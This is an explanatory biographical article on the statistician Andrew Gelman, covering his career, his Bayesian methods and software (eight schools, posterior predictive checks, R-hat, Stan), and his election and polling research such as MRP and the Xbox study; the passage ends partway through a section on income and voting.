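# Andrew Gelman: career, statistical work and blog

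## How did Gelman become a statistician, and where has he worked?

Andrew Gelman (born 1965) is an American statistician and political scientist at Columbia University in New York, where he is Higgins Professor of Statistics and professor of political science. He made his name with Bayesian methods, as co-author of the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* and as one of the developers of Stan, a free program for fitting Bayesian models. His page on Columbia's political science department website lists redistricting, police stops in New York City, arsenic in Bangladesh and radon in home basements among the subjects of his applied work. Many people outside statistics know him mainly from the blog he has run since 2004, where he criticises weak research. The economics newsletter Noahpinion introduced its interview with him, *Andrew Gelman, statistician*, by saying that of all those fighting bad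 statistics, perhaps none is "so fierce or so well-regarded".

Bayesian inference estimates something unknown by combining earlier knowledge with new data. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown quantity before seeing the data. A probability model then gives, for each of those values, how likely the observed data would be. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, produces the posterior distribution. In symbols, p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) p(y | θ), where θ is the unknown quantity and y the data. Suppose past elections suggest that a candidate will get about 50% of the vote, give or take 4 points, and a new poll of 100 people puts her at 60%, give or take 5. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, the posterior centres on about 54%, give or take 3. It is closer to the prior because the prior is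 slightly more precise than the poll. A poll of 10,000 people would have a sampling error of only half a point, so the prior would hardly matter.

### Mathematics, physics and a silicon wafer

Gelman entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1982 and studied mathematics and physics; he did not set out to be a statistician. *Curriculum Vitae* (Gelman, 2025) dates his mathematics degree to 1985 and his physics degree to 1986, though some other accounts give 1986 for both.

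In an autobiographical blog post, Gelman (2010) traced his doubts about mathematics back to high school and the training programme for the U.S. Mathematical Olympiad. At the time he ranked himself about twentieth among the 24 students. He later thought that he might have been nearer tenth, and that many of the others had just had more practice with olympiad problems. At MIT he went straight into advanced classes and did well in the exams, but by his second or third year he felt that he was missing the big picture. He thought theoretical mathematics was divided into the Cauchys and Riemanns and everybody else, and he did not want to be in the second group. He did not yet know about applied mathematics. Physics seemed more important to him than mathematics, but he felt he understood it even less.

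Gelman spent the summers of 1985 and 1986 in a physics laboratory at Bell Labs, AT&T's research organisation in New Jersey, under the physicist Loren Pfeiffer. The group was melting and refreezing thin films of silicon to improve their crystal structure. During this work, it found that silicon could stay solid well above its melting point, by about 20 degrees in Gelman's recollection. Melting normally begins at defects in the crystal, but in this set-up the wafer was hottest at its centre, where there were no defects.

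Nobody could measure that central temperature directly, because a thermometer inside the wafer would have spoiled the crystal. The group knew the positions and energies of the heat sources, the geometry of the wafer, its surface temperature and the width of the molten zone. Gelman programmed a finite-element model, which divides an object into small pieces and calculates how heat moves between them. He adjusted the model's parameters until its results matched the measurements, then looked up the temperature it gave for the centre. He wrote that this was "statistical inference, really, although I didn't know it at the time."

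That description is partly fair. He was using a model to estimate a quantity he could not see from quantities he could. But the procedure, as he tells it, was not yet Bayesian, because it had no prior distribution and gave a single best match without indicating how far off it might be. The finding also never went through review. In a later post, *Bell Labs* (2011), Gelman wrote that the superheating work was the one idea in the project that was truly his, and that it never quite got into publishable shape. He and Pfeiffer did publish other results from the laboratory with colleagues, in papers on silicon films in 1986 and 1987.

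### Rubin's course and the Harvard doctorate

In his last year at MIT, Gelman was applying to graduate schools in physics. He had also taken one of MIT's few statistics classes and liked it, so he asked a mathematics professor what to take next, and the professor sent him to Harvard. He sat in on two courses there and found one dull. Donald Rubin, a statistician who had done leading work on missing data and causal inference, taught the other, a data analysis course for about ten students. Gelman remembered it as exciting from the first day and full of open problems. He worried that statistics might be too easy to hold his interest, but Rubin assured him that the field had plenty left to solve. In April of his senior year, at the last moment, Gelman chose a doctorate in statistics over one in physics.

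Pfeiffer was disappointed when he heard, and told Gelman that statistics was a step down from physics. Gelman accepts that statistics is simpler, but says he was not a natural physicist.

Rubin's course also started Gelman towards Bayesian methods, though indirectly. He worked through every homework problem with the Neyman–Pearson theory he had learned in an earlier class. In that theory, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed around 1930, statisticians judge a procedure by how often it would go wrong if they repeated the study many times. Gelman wrote that he came to see "how hopeless it all is" only by taking the theory this seriously. Two years later, as a graduate student, he took a class in Bayesian statistics from John Carlin and was ready for an approach that begins with a model of the data. Rubin and Carlin later co-wrote *Bayesian Data Analysis* with him.

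He earned his master's degree at Harvard in 1987 and his doctorate there in 1990, with Rubin as his adviser. His thesis, *Topics in image reconstruction for emission tomography*, dealt with a form of medical scanning. The patient receives a radioactive tracer, and detectors around the body count the radiation it gives off. Each count roughly reflects the total amount of tracer along one line through the body, and the problem is to work out from these totals where the tracer is. Direct mathematical formulas can do this, but they account poorly for random variation in the counts and imperfections in the detectors. A statistical model can include both. As with the silicon wafer, the measurements are taken outside the object and the quantity of interest is inside it.

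While still a student, Gelman began publishing on elections with the political scientist Gary King, and this work eventually led to a second professorship.

During the winter before he finished, Gelman applied for jobs and had offers from Chicago and Berkeley. Bell Labs, where he had interviewed first, made an offer two days before he had to choose between the two universities, but he turned it down and chose Berkeley. That summer he spent six weeks in the statistics group at Bell Labs. According to the account in *Bell Labs*, he got almost nothing done until he thought of a way to check whether a computer simulation has run long enough to trust. He wrote up the idea and showed it to Rubin, and the two published a more formal version in 1992. Gelman says he knew at once that it was the best idea he would ever have.

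### Berkeley, 1990–1996

Gelman joined the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor in 1990. Neyman, whose theory had exasperated Gelman as a student, had largely created the statistics department there. Three of its professors, Speed, Pitman and Rice (2012), acknowledge in *A Brief History of the Statistics Department of the University of California* that for many years Berkeley was "generally unsympathetic to the Bayesian approach", and they name David Blackwell as the notable exception.

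In a 1997 essay, Leo Breiman, another Berkeley professor, argued that Bayesians were nowhere to be found when big practical problems needed solving. Breiman, who invented the random forest, a widely used prediction method, had searched an index of statistics articles for 1995 and 1996 and found almost 700 with "data" in their listing. Eight mentioned Bayesian methods, and only three appeared to apply them to actual data, with two or three unknown parameters each. Gelman (2006) replied on his blog that the search had missed his own 1996 toxicology paper, which fitted a model with 90 parameters. He thought Breiman had stopped looking for evidence against his position, in a department that then "encouraged outrageous anti-Bayesian attitudes". He also regretted that they had never found time to discuss it.

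Gelman's department at Berkeley voted against giving him tenure, which he does not attribute simply to his being a Bayesian. He says the department hired him because it thought he was the best applicant that year, although many of its members were never convinced by his work. Nobody there worked in his subfield, so even colleagues who wished him well could not easily judge his research. By his account, a faction opposed him and only scattered individuals supported him. When he came up for tenure, two professors wrote a report on his work that he describes as full of false statements, which he blames more on carelessness and overconfidence than on dishonesty. Despite the department's vote, the university sent the case to a further committee, but by then he had taken a job at Columbia. He says he left voluntarily, but grants that "kicked out" may not be such an inaccurate summary.

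This is one side's account, written years later and with evident feeling. The department and the two professors do not appear to have replied publicly. The department's published history confirms that it was generally cool towards Bayesian statistics, but not what happened in the vote. Gelman did have collaborators at Berkeley. He published a paper with Terry Speed in 1993 and later wrote a book on teaching statistics with Deborah Nolan, who had joined the department three years before him. Gelman thinks the episode did him some good, and has written that he might have ended up with a smug view of the whole system if every promotion had gone smoothly.

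### Columbia and outside work

Columbia appointed Gelman associate professor of statistics in 1996 and full professor in 2000. His work on elections also helped establish him in the social sciences. From 1998 to 2002 he was founding director of a programme in quantitative methods for social scientists, and in 2002 he became professor of political science while remaining professor of statistics. He has directed the university's Applied Statistics Center since its founding in 2006 and has held the Higgins professorship since 2017. He has also been a visiting professor at Harvard and at Sciences Po in Paris.

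Public agencies, including the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Office of Naval Research, have funded much of Gelman's research. He has also consulted for companies. The longest engagement he lists was with the drug maker Novartis, from 2010 to 2017, for statistical modelling, computing and data analysis. From 2020 to 2025 he was an Amazon Scholar, a position for academics who work with the company alongside their university posts. He also worked on sample surveys for the U.S. Postal Service in 1998 and 1999, and for the bank JP Morgan Chase in 2021 and 2022. Lawyers have hired him too, usually to assess surveys. In 2006 he submitted an expert report for the American Civil Liberties Union in a case against the U.S. Attorney General.

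### Honours

The American Statistical Association has given Gelman its Outstanding Statistical Application award three times, each time for a paper he wrote with co-authors. The 1998 award went to the toxicology paper that Breiman's search had missed. It models how a chemical passes through the human body. Measurements alone could not determine all 90 parameters, and the paper explains in detail why the analysis needed prior information to reach reasonable results.

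The 2000 award was for "Not asked and not answered", which deals with missing answers in sets of surveys, where some people skipped questions and some surveys left them out. It extends multiple imputation, Rubin's technique of filling each gap several times with plausible values so that the results reflect the uncertainty about what is missing. The third award, in 2008, was for "How many people do you know in prison?", which uses survey answers to questions of that form to study social networks. If acquaintances were spread evenly through society, the answers would vary only by chance and by how many people each respondent knows. Any variation beyond that shows how unevenly contact with a group such as prisoners is spread.

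In 2003 Gelman received the Presidents' Award of the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies (COPSS), a leading prize for younger statisticians. Winners at the time had to be under 41 throughout the award year, and he was 38. According to COPSS's *Presidents' Award*, the committee may reward either one exceptional contribution or an outstanding body of work. Its list gives citations for winners from 2004 onwards but only a name for Gelman, so it does not show whether he won for a particular paper. He and his five co-authors shared the 2016 DeGroot Prize from the International Society for Bayesian Analysis for the third edition of *Bayesian Data Analysis*.

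Two academies have since elected him for his work as a whole. He joined the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2020. Its profile, *Andrew Gelman*, mentions his papers on voting and redistricting, and one on the death penalty that a U.S. Supreme Court opinion cited. It also credits him with developing a method for estimating public opinion from surveys, and with statistical software that thousands of researchers use. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in April 2026. He was one of 120 new members that year, chosen for "distinguished and continuing achievements in original research", according to Columbia University's *Three Columbians Elected to the National Academy of Sciences* (2026).

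## What do his Bayesian methods and the software Stan do?

Gelman's work on Bayesian methods covers the whole of a data analysis, from writing down a model and computing its results to finding out where it is wrong. The main account of this work is *Bayesian Data Analysis*. Gelman wrote the first two editions (1995 and 2003) with John Carlin, Hal Stern and his former teacher Donald Rubin. David Dunson and Aki Vehtari joined them for the third (2013), which is free for non-commercial use from the book's home page.

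The book breaks a Bayesian analysis into three steps. The analyst first sets up a probability model for all the quantities in the problem, those she can observe and those she wants to learn about. She then computes the posterior distribution of the unknown quantities. Finally, she checks whether the model fits the data and whether its conclusions make sense. If either check fails, she changes the model and starts again. In their preface to the third edition, Gelman, Carlin and colleagues (2013) say they focus on "practice rather than philosophy", and most of the examples come from their own or other people's research.

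Checking the model was the contentious part in 1995. In a 2026 blog post, *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book*, Gelman recalls an "absolutely horrible attitude" among Bayesians of the early 1990s, who thought models were subjective and so nobody should check them.

### Eight schools and partial pooling

The book's best-known example is a study of coaching for the verbal part of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each of eight high schools in New Jersey had its own randomised experiment, and Rubin analysed the results together in 1981. Scores ran from 200 to 800, and 8 points correspond to about one more correct answer. The table gives the data and the results of the full Bayesian analysis, both from *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009). The fourth column shows the results of a simpler formula, given below.

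| School | Estimated effect (y) | Standard error (σ) | Estimate if μ = 8 and τ = 5 | Full analysis: estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 10 | 11 (8) |
| B | 8 | 10 | 8 | 7 (6) |
| C | −3 | 16 | 7 | 6 (8) |
| D | 7 | 11 | 8 | 7 (7) |
| E | −1 | 9 | 6 | 5 (6) |
| F | 1 | 11 | 7 | 6 (7) |
| G | 18 | 10 | 10 | 10 (7) |
| H | 12 | 18 | 8 | 8 (8) |

Coaching in school A seems to have added 28 points, but the standard error is 15, so much of that could be luck. The eight estimates have a standard deviation of 10, about the same as their standard errors, so chance could explain most of the differences between schools. An analyst could still take each estimate at face value, or she could assume that coaching worked equally well everywhere and give every school the average of about 8 points.

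A multilevel model, which describes data in groups and also how the groups vary, gives a compromise. It treats the schools' true effects as draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. For known μ and τ, the posterior estimate for a school is

estimate = (y/σ² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

Each school's estimate is a weighted average of its own result and the overall mean. With μ = 8 and τ = 5, school A's result has a weight of 1/225 and the mean has a weight of 1/25, nine times as much. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 28 + 0.9 × 8 = 10. School G's raw result was only 18, but its smaller standard error of 10 gives that result a fifth of the weight, so its estimate is also 10. This method, called partial pooling, pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the group's own data are noisy. The pull is also stronger when τ is smaller, because the other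 seven results are more informative about the eighth school when the schools are more alike.

In practice nobody knows μ and τ, so the full analysis estimates them together with the eight effects. Given the data, the most probable value of τ is zero, but values up to about 10 remain plausible. Averaging over the possible values of μ and τ gives school A an estimated effect of 11 points with a standard deviation of 8. Fixing μ and τ would have given a standard deviation of less than 5, which understates the uncertainty.

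Gelman and colleagues tested whether pooling helps by simulating 1,000 versions of the study in which the true effects varied between schools with a standard deviation of 5. They compared every pair of schools. The usual separate estimates produced at least one statistically significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences pointed in the right direction. With the multilevel model, the figures were 5% and 89%. However, the model finds fewer differences, including real ones. The test also favoured the model, because the simulated effects came from a bell curve, as the model assumes. Pooling would underestimate the effect of an exceptional programme at one school.

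### Checking a model against its own data

A posterior predictive check uses simulation to look for such failures. The analyst draws a set of values for the unknown quantities from the posterior, uses them to simulate a data set of the same size and shape as the real one, and repeats this many times. She then picks a feature of the data and checks whether its real value would be unusual among the simulated ones.

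For the eight schools, that feature could be the largest estimated effect, which was 28 points. If 300 of 1,000 simulated studies contain a larger one, 28 is consistent with the model. If only five do, the model probably makes effects that large too rare. The proportion is a posterior predictive p-value, Pr(T(y_rep) > T(y) | y), where T is the chosen feature, y the real data and y_rep the simulated data. Gelman generally prefers graphs to p-values for checking a model, because a graph can show how the model misfits the data.

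George Box and Rubin had proposed related ideas in the early 1980s. The main early paper on these checks, *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996), starts from the brain-scan problem in Gelman's thesis. A conventional test of fit was hard to construct for the model in that problem, and perhaps impossible even in theory.

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), by Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a broader argument for checking models. Gelman and Shalizi disagree with the many philosophers and statisticians who think of Bayesian learning as a gradual shift of belief among a list of possible hypotheses. They argue that in social science the true model is never on the list. Updating can only move probability among the models on it.

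They support this with a result about what happens when every model on the list is wrong. With n observations, the posterior behaves roughly as

p(θ | y) ≈ p(θ) exp{−n(d(θ) − d\*)}

where d(θ) measures how far the model with value θ is from the real source of the data, and d\* is the smallest such distance available. As n grows, the probability collects on the values closest to the truth. But the formula depends only on the difference between d(θ) and d\*. The posterior can therefore become very confident about the best of a bad lot, and nothing in it shows how bad the lot is. Adding a hypothesis for "none of the above" does not solve the problem, because nobody can say how probable the data would be under it.

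Researchers can run a predictive check without a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi compare this with physics around 1900, when physicists could see that Newton's theory had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. In Gelman and Shalizi's example, researchers first modeled voting as if income had the same effect in every U.S. state. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that it did not, so the researchers let the effect vary. The prior distribution is also an assumption of the model, so it can be tested in the same way, and it need not express anyone's personal beliefs.

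A contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this position "falsificationist Bayesianism", after Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute its theories. Gelman and Shalizi take it for granted that a model is false, and want to know whether its errors would undermine the conclusions they need.

Critics object that these checks use the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Bayarri and Castellanos (2008), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, warn that this can make the p-values extremely conservative, so bad models pass. They explain in their *Rejoinder* (2008) that this happens because the parameters of a badly fitting model shift to accommodate the data, and the simulations shift with them. In an extreme case, an analyst fits a bell curve with an unknown mean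 and a vague prior, then uses the average of the data to check the model. The simulated averages will centre on the real one however poor the model is.

Gelman accepts the mathematics but not the complaint. In his *Comment* (2008) on the paper, he says he wants to see how the data differ from his model. Because he already knows the model is wrong, he does not aim to reject true models at a fixed rate and false ones as often as possible. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), he calls the unusual distribution of the p-values "a feature not a bug". He has conceded that the check seems inappropriate in one of the two cases in his *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (2013), though he finds its reluctance to reject desirable in the other.

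The reply works well for a check that fails, since a visible misfit is informative whatever the error rate, but less well for one that passes. Gelman and Shalizi themselves say that passing a check is weak evidence for a model unless the check would probably have caught a false one, and the critics doubt that it would. Statisticians are still proposing alternatives. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) describes a method whose p-values are uniform when the model is correct, which lets the analyst control how often she rejects a correct model.

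### R-hat: has the computation run long enough?

All of this assumes that the analyst has the right posterior. Most multilevel models have no exact formula for it, so researchers use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which estimates the posterior by drawing a long sequence, or chain, of random samples from it. The chain will normally cover the whole posterior in the right proportions if given unlimited time, but in a limited run it can stay in one region and still look stable.

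The idea that came to Gelman at Bell Labs, and that he and Rubin published in 1992, was to run several chains from widely spread starting points and compare them. If the chains have all reached the same distribution, pooling them should give about the same variance as each has alone. The Gelman–Rubin diagnostic, or R-hat, measures this:

R̂ = √{ [ (N − 1)/N × W + B/N ] / W }

N is the number of draws in each chain, W is the average variance within the chains, and B/N is the variance of the chains' means. Suppose four chains, each with 1,000 draws and a variance of 1, have means of 0, 0, 0 and 2. Then W is 1, B/N is also 1, and R-hat is about 1.41. If all four means were equal, R-hat would be almost exactly 1. Gelman and Rubin took an R-hat of 1.1 as a sign that running the chains longer would gain little. A later version cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, which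 reveals a chain that is still drifting.

R-hat became probably the most widely used check of its kind, but Gelman later helped show that it had serious flaws. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) simulated sets of four chains in which one chain had a third of the variance of the others. R-hat did not detect the error because the chains had the same mean. It also failed to detect a chain in the wrong place when the distribution's tails were so heavy that its variance was infinite.

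Their revision, published in a journal in 2021, replaces the draws with their ranks and converts these to a bell-curve scale, so that extreme values cannot dominate the calculation. To detect chains that differ in spread, it also "folds" the draws by measuring how far each lies from the median. Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and lowering the limit for R-hat from 1.1 to 1.01, because they had seen it fall below 1.1 well before the chains had settled. They also recommend an effective sample size above 400. Because successive draws resemble one another, this figure estimates how many independent draws would carry the same information. Chains that meet these limits may still all have missed the same region.

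### Stan

As late as 2009, Gelman recommended the program Bugs for fitting multilevel models. Bugs let users write their own models, but it mostly updated the unknown quantities one or a few at a time, which is slow when they depend strongly on each other. Stan, which Gelman and colleagues released in 2012, also had a modelling language but used a faster general method to fit the models. Bob Carpenter led the design of the language, and Matt Hoffman developed the sampling method with Gelman. Other early developers included Daniel Lee, Ben Goodrich, Michael Betancourt, Marcus Brubaker, Jiqiang Guo, Peter Li and Allen Riddell.

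A Stan user declares the data and the unknown quantities and then writes the model. For the eight schools, the model itself takes two lines:

```
theta ~ normal(mu, tau);
y ~ normal(theta, sigma);
```

The first line models the schools' true effects as following a bell curve, and the second adds the sampling error. Stan turns the program into fast machine code and draws samples from the posterior. To try a different model, the user changes a line and runs the program again.

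The method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which physicists invented. It treats the posterior as a landscape in which the most probable values lie at the bottom of a valley. The algorithm places a ball at the current values, pushes it in a random direction and uses the slope to calculate its path. The place where the ball stops becomes the next draw, after a correction for errors in the calculation. Older methods move in small random steps and can take a very long time to cross the valley.

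Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores a model's possible parameter values by simulating a rolling ball, and the user has to choose how long the ball rolls. If it stops too soon, the method is little better than random steps, and if it rolls too long, it comes back to where it started. The No-U-Turn Sampler, which Hoffman and Gelman introduced in 2011, extends the path until it begins to double back and then picks a point along it, so users no longer have to tune the length for each new model.

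The eight-schools example shows the change. It has ten unknown quantities: eight effects, μ and τ. In a comment under Carpenter's blog post *Show, don't tell*, Gelman recalls that he and his coauthors removed nine of them by algebra in *Bayesian Data Analysis* because ten were too awkward to handle. In Stan he leaves all ten in, which makes the model easier to extend.

Stan is still free and in active development, and people can run it from R, Python and Julia. Its competitors include PyMC. Because Stan's method needs slopes, it cannot directly sample an unknown that takes only whole-number values, so the user has to sum over the possible values instead. Multilevel models can also have funnel-shaped posteriors, which are hard to sample. When τ is close to zero, the schools' effects are confined to a narrow range, and a step that suits the wide part of the funnel is too long there.

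The most common complaint about Stan is its speed, and Gelman shares it. When Carpenter asked him for an example, Gelman sent a model that fits a straight line to points whose horizontal positions are uncertain. Even after Carpenter rewrote it, running four chains at Stan's default length left R-hat values above 1.2. Taking ten times as many draws fixed that, but the effective sample size was only about a hundredth of the number of draws. Carpenter then asked the AI model GPT-5 to remove the uncertain positions by algebra. The new program worked the first time and raised the effective sample size to about half the number of draws. Gelman agreed that this was good practice but still preferred the long version, for the same reason as with the eight schools.

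With faster samplers, users may not have to make that choice. Carpenter recommends Adrian Seyboldt's Nutpie, which already runs Stan models and adapts more quickly to the shape of the posterior. He and his colleagues are developing another sampler, WALNUTS, and report that in some tests it reaches a given accuracy up to four times faster than Stan. He does not expect it to handle every badly shaped posterior.

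### From three steps to a workflow

The three steps describe work on one model, with revisions. In practice, as Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) write in *Bayesian workflow*, analysts fit a series of models. Some are hopeless because of a poor fit, a badly chosen prior or a programming error, but these failures are unavoidable steps towards a useful model. The preprint led to a book, *Bayesian Workflow* (2026), by Gelman, Vehtari, Richard McElreath and eight others. It has fewer than 200 pages of main text and about 300 pages of case studies, and the PDF is now free, according to a notice on the Stan forum.

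One of the case studies, which also appears in the preprint, predicts how often professional golfers sink a putt from a given distance. The first model is a standard regression curve. The second uses geometry: the ball drops if the angle of the shot is accurate enough, and the margin for error shrinks with distance. This model is easier to interpret and fits the original data well, but not the new data, which include many more long putts. Later versions add how hard the golfer hits the ball, and finally a fudge factor for the remaining misfit. In another example, about the motion of a planet, the chains disagree with one another, and the cause turns out to be the model itself.

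In *The Bayesian Workflow book is coming!*, Gelman describes the book as "all the things missing from BDA" (*Bayesian Data Analysis*). One of them is experimenting with simulated data. Before trusting a method, the analyst generates data from an invented situation where she knows the answer and checks whether the method recovers it. A method that fails under these ideal conditions will not do better with real data.

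The new book also makes more use of strong priors. In *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book*, Gelman admits to "a bit of the Bayesian cringe" in *Bayesian Data Analysis*, meaning a reluctance to rely on prior information. He changed his mind partly because of the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings don't hold when researchers repeat the studies. He learned from it that what people know before an experiment is often about as valuable as the experiment itself.

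An analyst who keeps revising a model until it seems to fit the data well may only be describing the quirks of one data set, and the final posterior doesn't account for the models she abandoned. Gelman and colleagues recommend presenting several models when they lead to different conclusions and none is clearly better. Readers can then see how much the conclusions depend on the choice of model, provided the analyst has kept a record of what she tried.

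## What has he contributed to the study of voters and to the teaching of regression?

Gelman minored in political science at college. In a 2020 Stats + Stories podcast interview, *Can You Still Predict Elections?*, he recalls going to political science seminars as a graduate student because his best friend was doing a doctorate in the subject. He found that a statistician could contribute. One of his first projects was the seats–votes curve, which shows the share of a legislature's seats a party would win with each share of the vote. He did much of this early work with Gary King.

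### Why polls swing when results are predictable

Michael Dukakis led George Bush by 17 percentage points in the polls at one point in the 1988 presidential campaign, but lost by 8. Political scientists could predict presidential results months ahead from "fundamentals" such as the economy and party loyalties. Steven Rosenstone's model missed the national vote by 0.3 points in 1984 and 0.2 in 1988, while polls from the same stage of those campaigns missed by an average of 5.3 and 2.8.

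Gelman and King tried to explain both facts in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls So Variable* (1993), using more than 67,000 individual responses from 49 polls in the 1988 campaign and overall poll results from the campaigns of 1952 to 1992. They also gave a plainer account in a book chapter, *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*. Sampling error was typically about 4 points, too small to explain polls that often moved by 10 or 20. Question wording made little difference to the candidates' support. The shares of undecided Republicans and undecided Democrats rose and fell together. If voters had told pollsters they were undecided because they were embarrassed to back a candidate who was doing badly, one share should have risen as the other fell.

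Their own explanation was that people answer early polls sincerely but with little information. They learn from the campaign where the candidates stand, and by election day they vote on their "enlightened preferences", much as they would if they knew all the important facts. Dukakis had just run against Jesse Jackson, who was well to his left, so Dukakis at first looked more conservative than he was. Between July and October the share of the public who saw him as a liberal rose from 35% to 51%.

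The party conventions gave further evidence. From 1964 to 1992, Republican support rose after every Republican convention and fell after all but one of the Democratic ones. Conventions are scheduled in advance and largely predictable, so a well-informed voter would have allowed for them already. Gelman and King said they could not prove their explanation, only show that it was consistent with the data.

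Gelman later changed his mind about much of this. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) analysed repeated interviews with 83,283 people over the last 45 days of the 2012 campaign. Mitt Romney seemed to surge mainly because discouraged Democrats had become less likely to answer the survey and Republicans more likely. Few voters had switched to him. On the political science site Good Authority, Gelman called this explanation "a major change in my thinking" since the 1993 paper and added that "we never thought of that."

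He and King had come close to this explanation. They had checked whether people who took part in a poll became undecided, but that figure leaves out people who refuse to take part. The 2012 result may not explain all of the swings in 1988, however. Gelman and King had found that the balance of Democrats and Republicans in their polls stayed roughly constant, and it should have shifted if one side had stopped answering in large numbers.

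### Redistricting

American states redraw their electoral districts every ten years, after the census, and the party in charge often draws the lines to help itself. Some political scientists thought redistricting protected sitting politicians, and others thought it made little difference. In *Enhancing Democracy Through Legislative Redistricting* (1994), Gelman and King concluded that even partisan redistricting usually left a state with a fairer and more responsive electoral system than keeping the old map would have.

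Their data covered 30 state legislatures from 1968 to 1988, with 267 statewide elections, 29,679 district contests and 60 redistrictings. To find out who had really controlled each new map, they sent questionnaires to every state legislature and interviewed officials, judges, lawyers and politicians. They finished classifying the maps before calculating any results, so that the results could not influence the classification.

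They measured two things. Responsiveness is the change in a party's expected share of seats, S, for a small change in its average share of the vote, v:

responsiveness = [E(S | v + 0.01) − E(S | v − 0.01)] / 0.02

When responsiveness is 2, about the average in their data, a party that gains 1% of the vote gains 2% of the seats. Partisan bias is a departure from equal treatment of the parties. If the Democrats would win 75% of the seats with 55% of the vote, the Republicans should also win 75% with the same share.

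Gelman and King compared each election with the previous one in the same state. A new district map raised responsiveness by about half a point on average, though the effect had disappeared by the fourth election. They studied bias only in the 16 states where both parties had been competitive. About three quarters of the bias in one election carried over to the next when the map stayed the same, compared with about a seventh when it changed.

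A party that controlled redistricting could still expect about 6% more of the seats than if its opponents had controlled it. But the most effective gerrymanders typically replaced a large bias towards one party with a small bias towards the other. A party that wants more seats has to move supporters out of its safe districts, which leaves it with narrower margins. New boundaries also separate politicians from voters who know them, and some retire rather than run again.

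The paper compares a new map with an old one, not a partisan map with a neutral one. Readers who miss this could easily mistake it for a defence of gerrymandering. Gelman and King in fact found good reason to require both parties to agree on new maps, and they acknowledged that individual plans could be very unfair. Their data stop in 1988, and Gelman said in the Stats + Stories interview that gerrymandering had become worse, so the average result may no longer hold.

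### Estimating opinion in small groups

Gelman's most widely used contribution to opinion research is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). Poststratification is the simpler part. Suppose that 80% of the people in a sample are men, of whom 60% support a policy, and 20% are women, of whom 40% do. The raw level of support is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56%. If the population is half men and half women, the pollster gives each group its true weight instead, and the estimate becomes 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50%. In general,

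estimate = Σ Nⱼyⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

where Nⱼ is the number of people in group j of the population and yⱼ is the estimated support in that group.

Estimating opinion is difficult because it also depends on age, education, ethnicity and place. In *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*, Gelman (2021) counts 8,000 groups by combining four age groups, two sexes, four ethnic categories, five levels of education and 50 states. Even 20,000 respondents would average only two or three per group, and many groups would have none. If a group's only two respondents both support the policy, its raw estimate is a useless 100%.

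The multilevel model deals with this by building each group's estimate from its characteristics:

Pr(support) = logit⁻¹(baseline + state + age + sex + education + …)

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model estimates a separate term for each state, each age group and so on, and partial pooling pulls the terms with little data towards the average. The sample may include no young women from Wyoming, but the model can still produce an estimate for them from the data on other young people, other women and other residents of Wyoming. The pollster then weights each of the 8,000 estimates by its group's true size. To get a figure for Wyoming alone, she uses only the Wyoming groups.

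### The Xbox study

The best-known test of MRP used a sample so unrepresentative that most pollsters would have rejected it. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (2015), Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, including Gelman, analysed a survey that ran on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform for the last 45 days of the 2012 presidential campaign. It produced 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Romney, but he lost the election.

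The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 groups by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. They took the group sizes from the 2008 exit polls, so in principle they could have made the same estimates during the campaign. On the day before the election, their adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's national support differed from the result by 0.6 percentage points. Half of the estimates for the states and Washington, D.C., were within 1.8 points. Women over 65 seem unlikely to take an Xbox poll, but the estimate for them was 49.5%, against 48.5% in the exit poll. The largest error among the 30 biggest subgroups was 7 points, for white moderates.

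The researchers analysed only one election, after it was over. They also knew how each respondent had voted four years earlier, which is a very strong predictor of the next vote. MRP has less useful information when an issue cuts across party lines. Gelman suggests this is one reason adjusted polls did better in British parliamentary elections than in the Brexit referendum.

MRP corrects only for the characteristics in the model. If the people in a group who answer a survey think differently from those who don't, weighting the group correctly does not remove that bias. In 2020 even polls that adjusted for demographics and party were off by about 2 points on average. The model can also spread errors between states, because it estimates opinion in Wyoming partly from similar states, and the polls may be wrong in all of them. The census does not record party or past votes, so pollsters also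 have to estimate the sizes of those groups.

News organisations mostly get MRP estimates from polling companies. YouGov has used MRP for CBS News's election estimates in the United States, and Sky News published YouGov's constituency estimates before Britain's 2024 general election.

### Red states and blue states

In *Red State, Blue State, Rich State, Poor State* (2008), Gelman and four co-authors examined how income relates to voting. Within states, richer people were more likely to vote Republican, yet Republicans did well in poor states such as Mississippi and Democrats in rich ones such as Connecticut. This difference between states led some commentators to conclude mistakenly that the rich now voted Democratic and the poor Republican.

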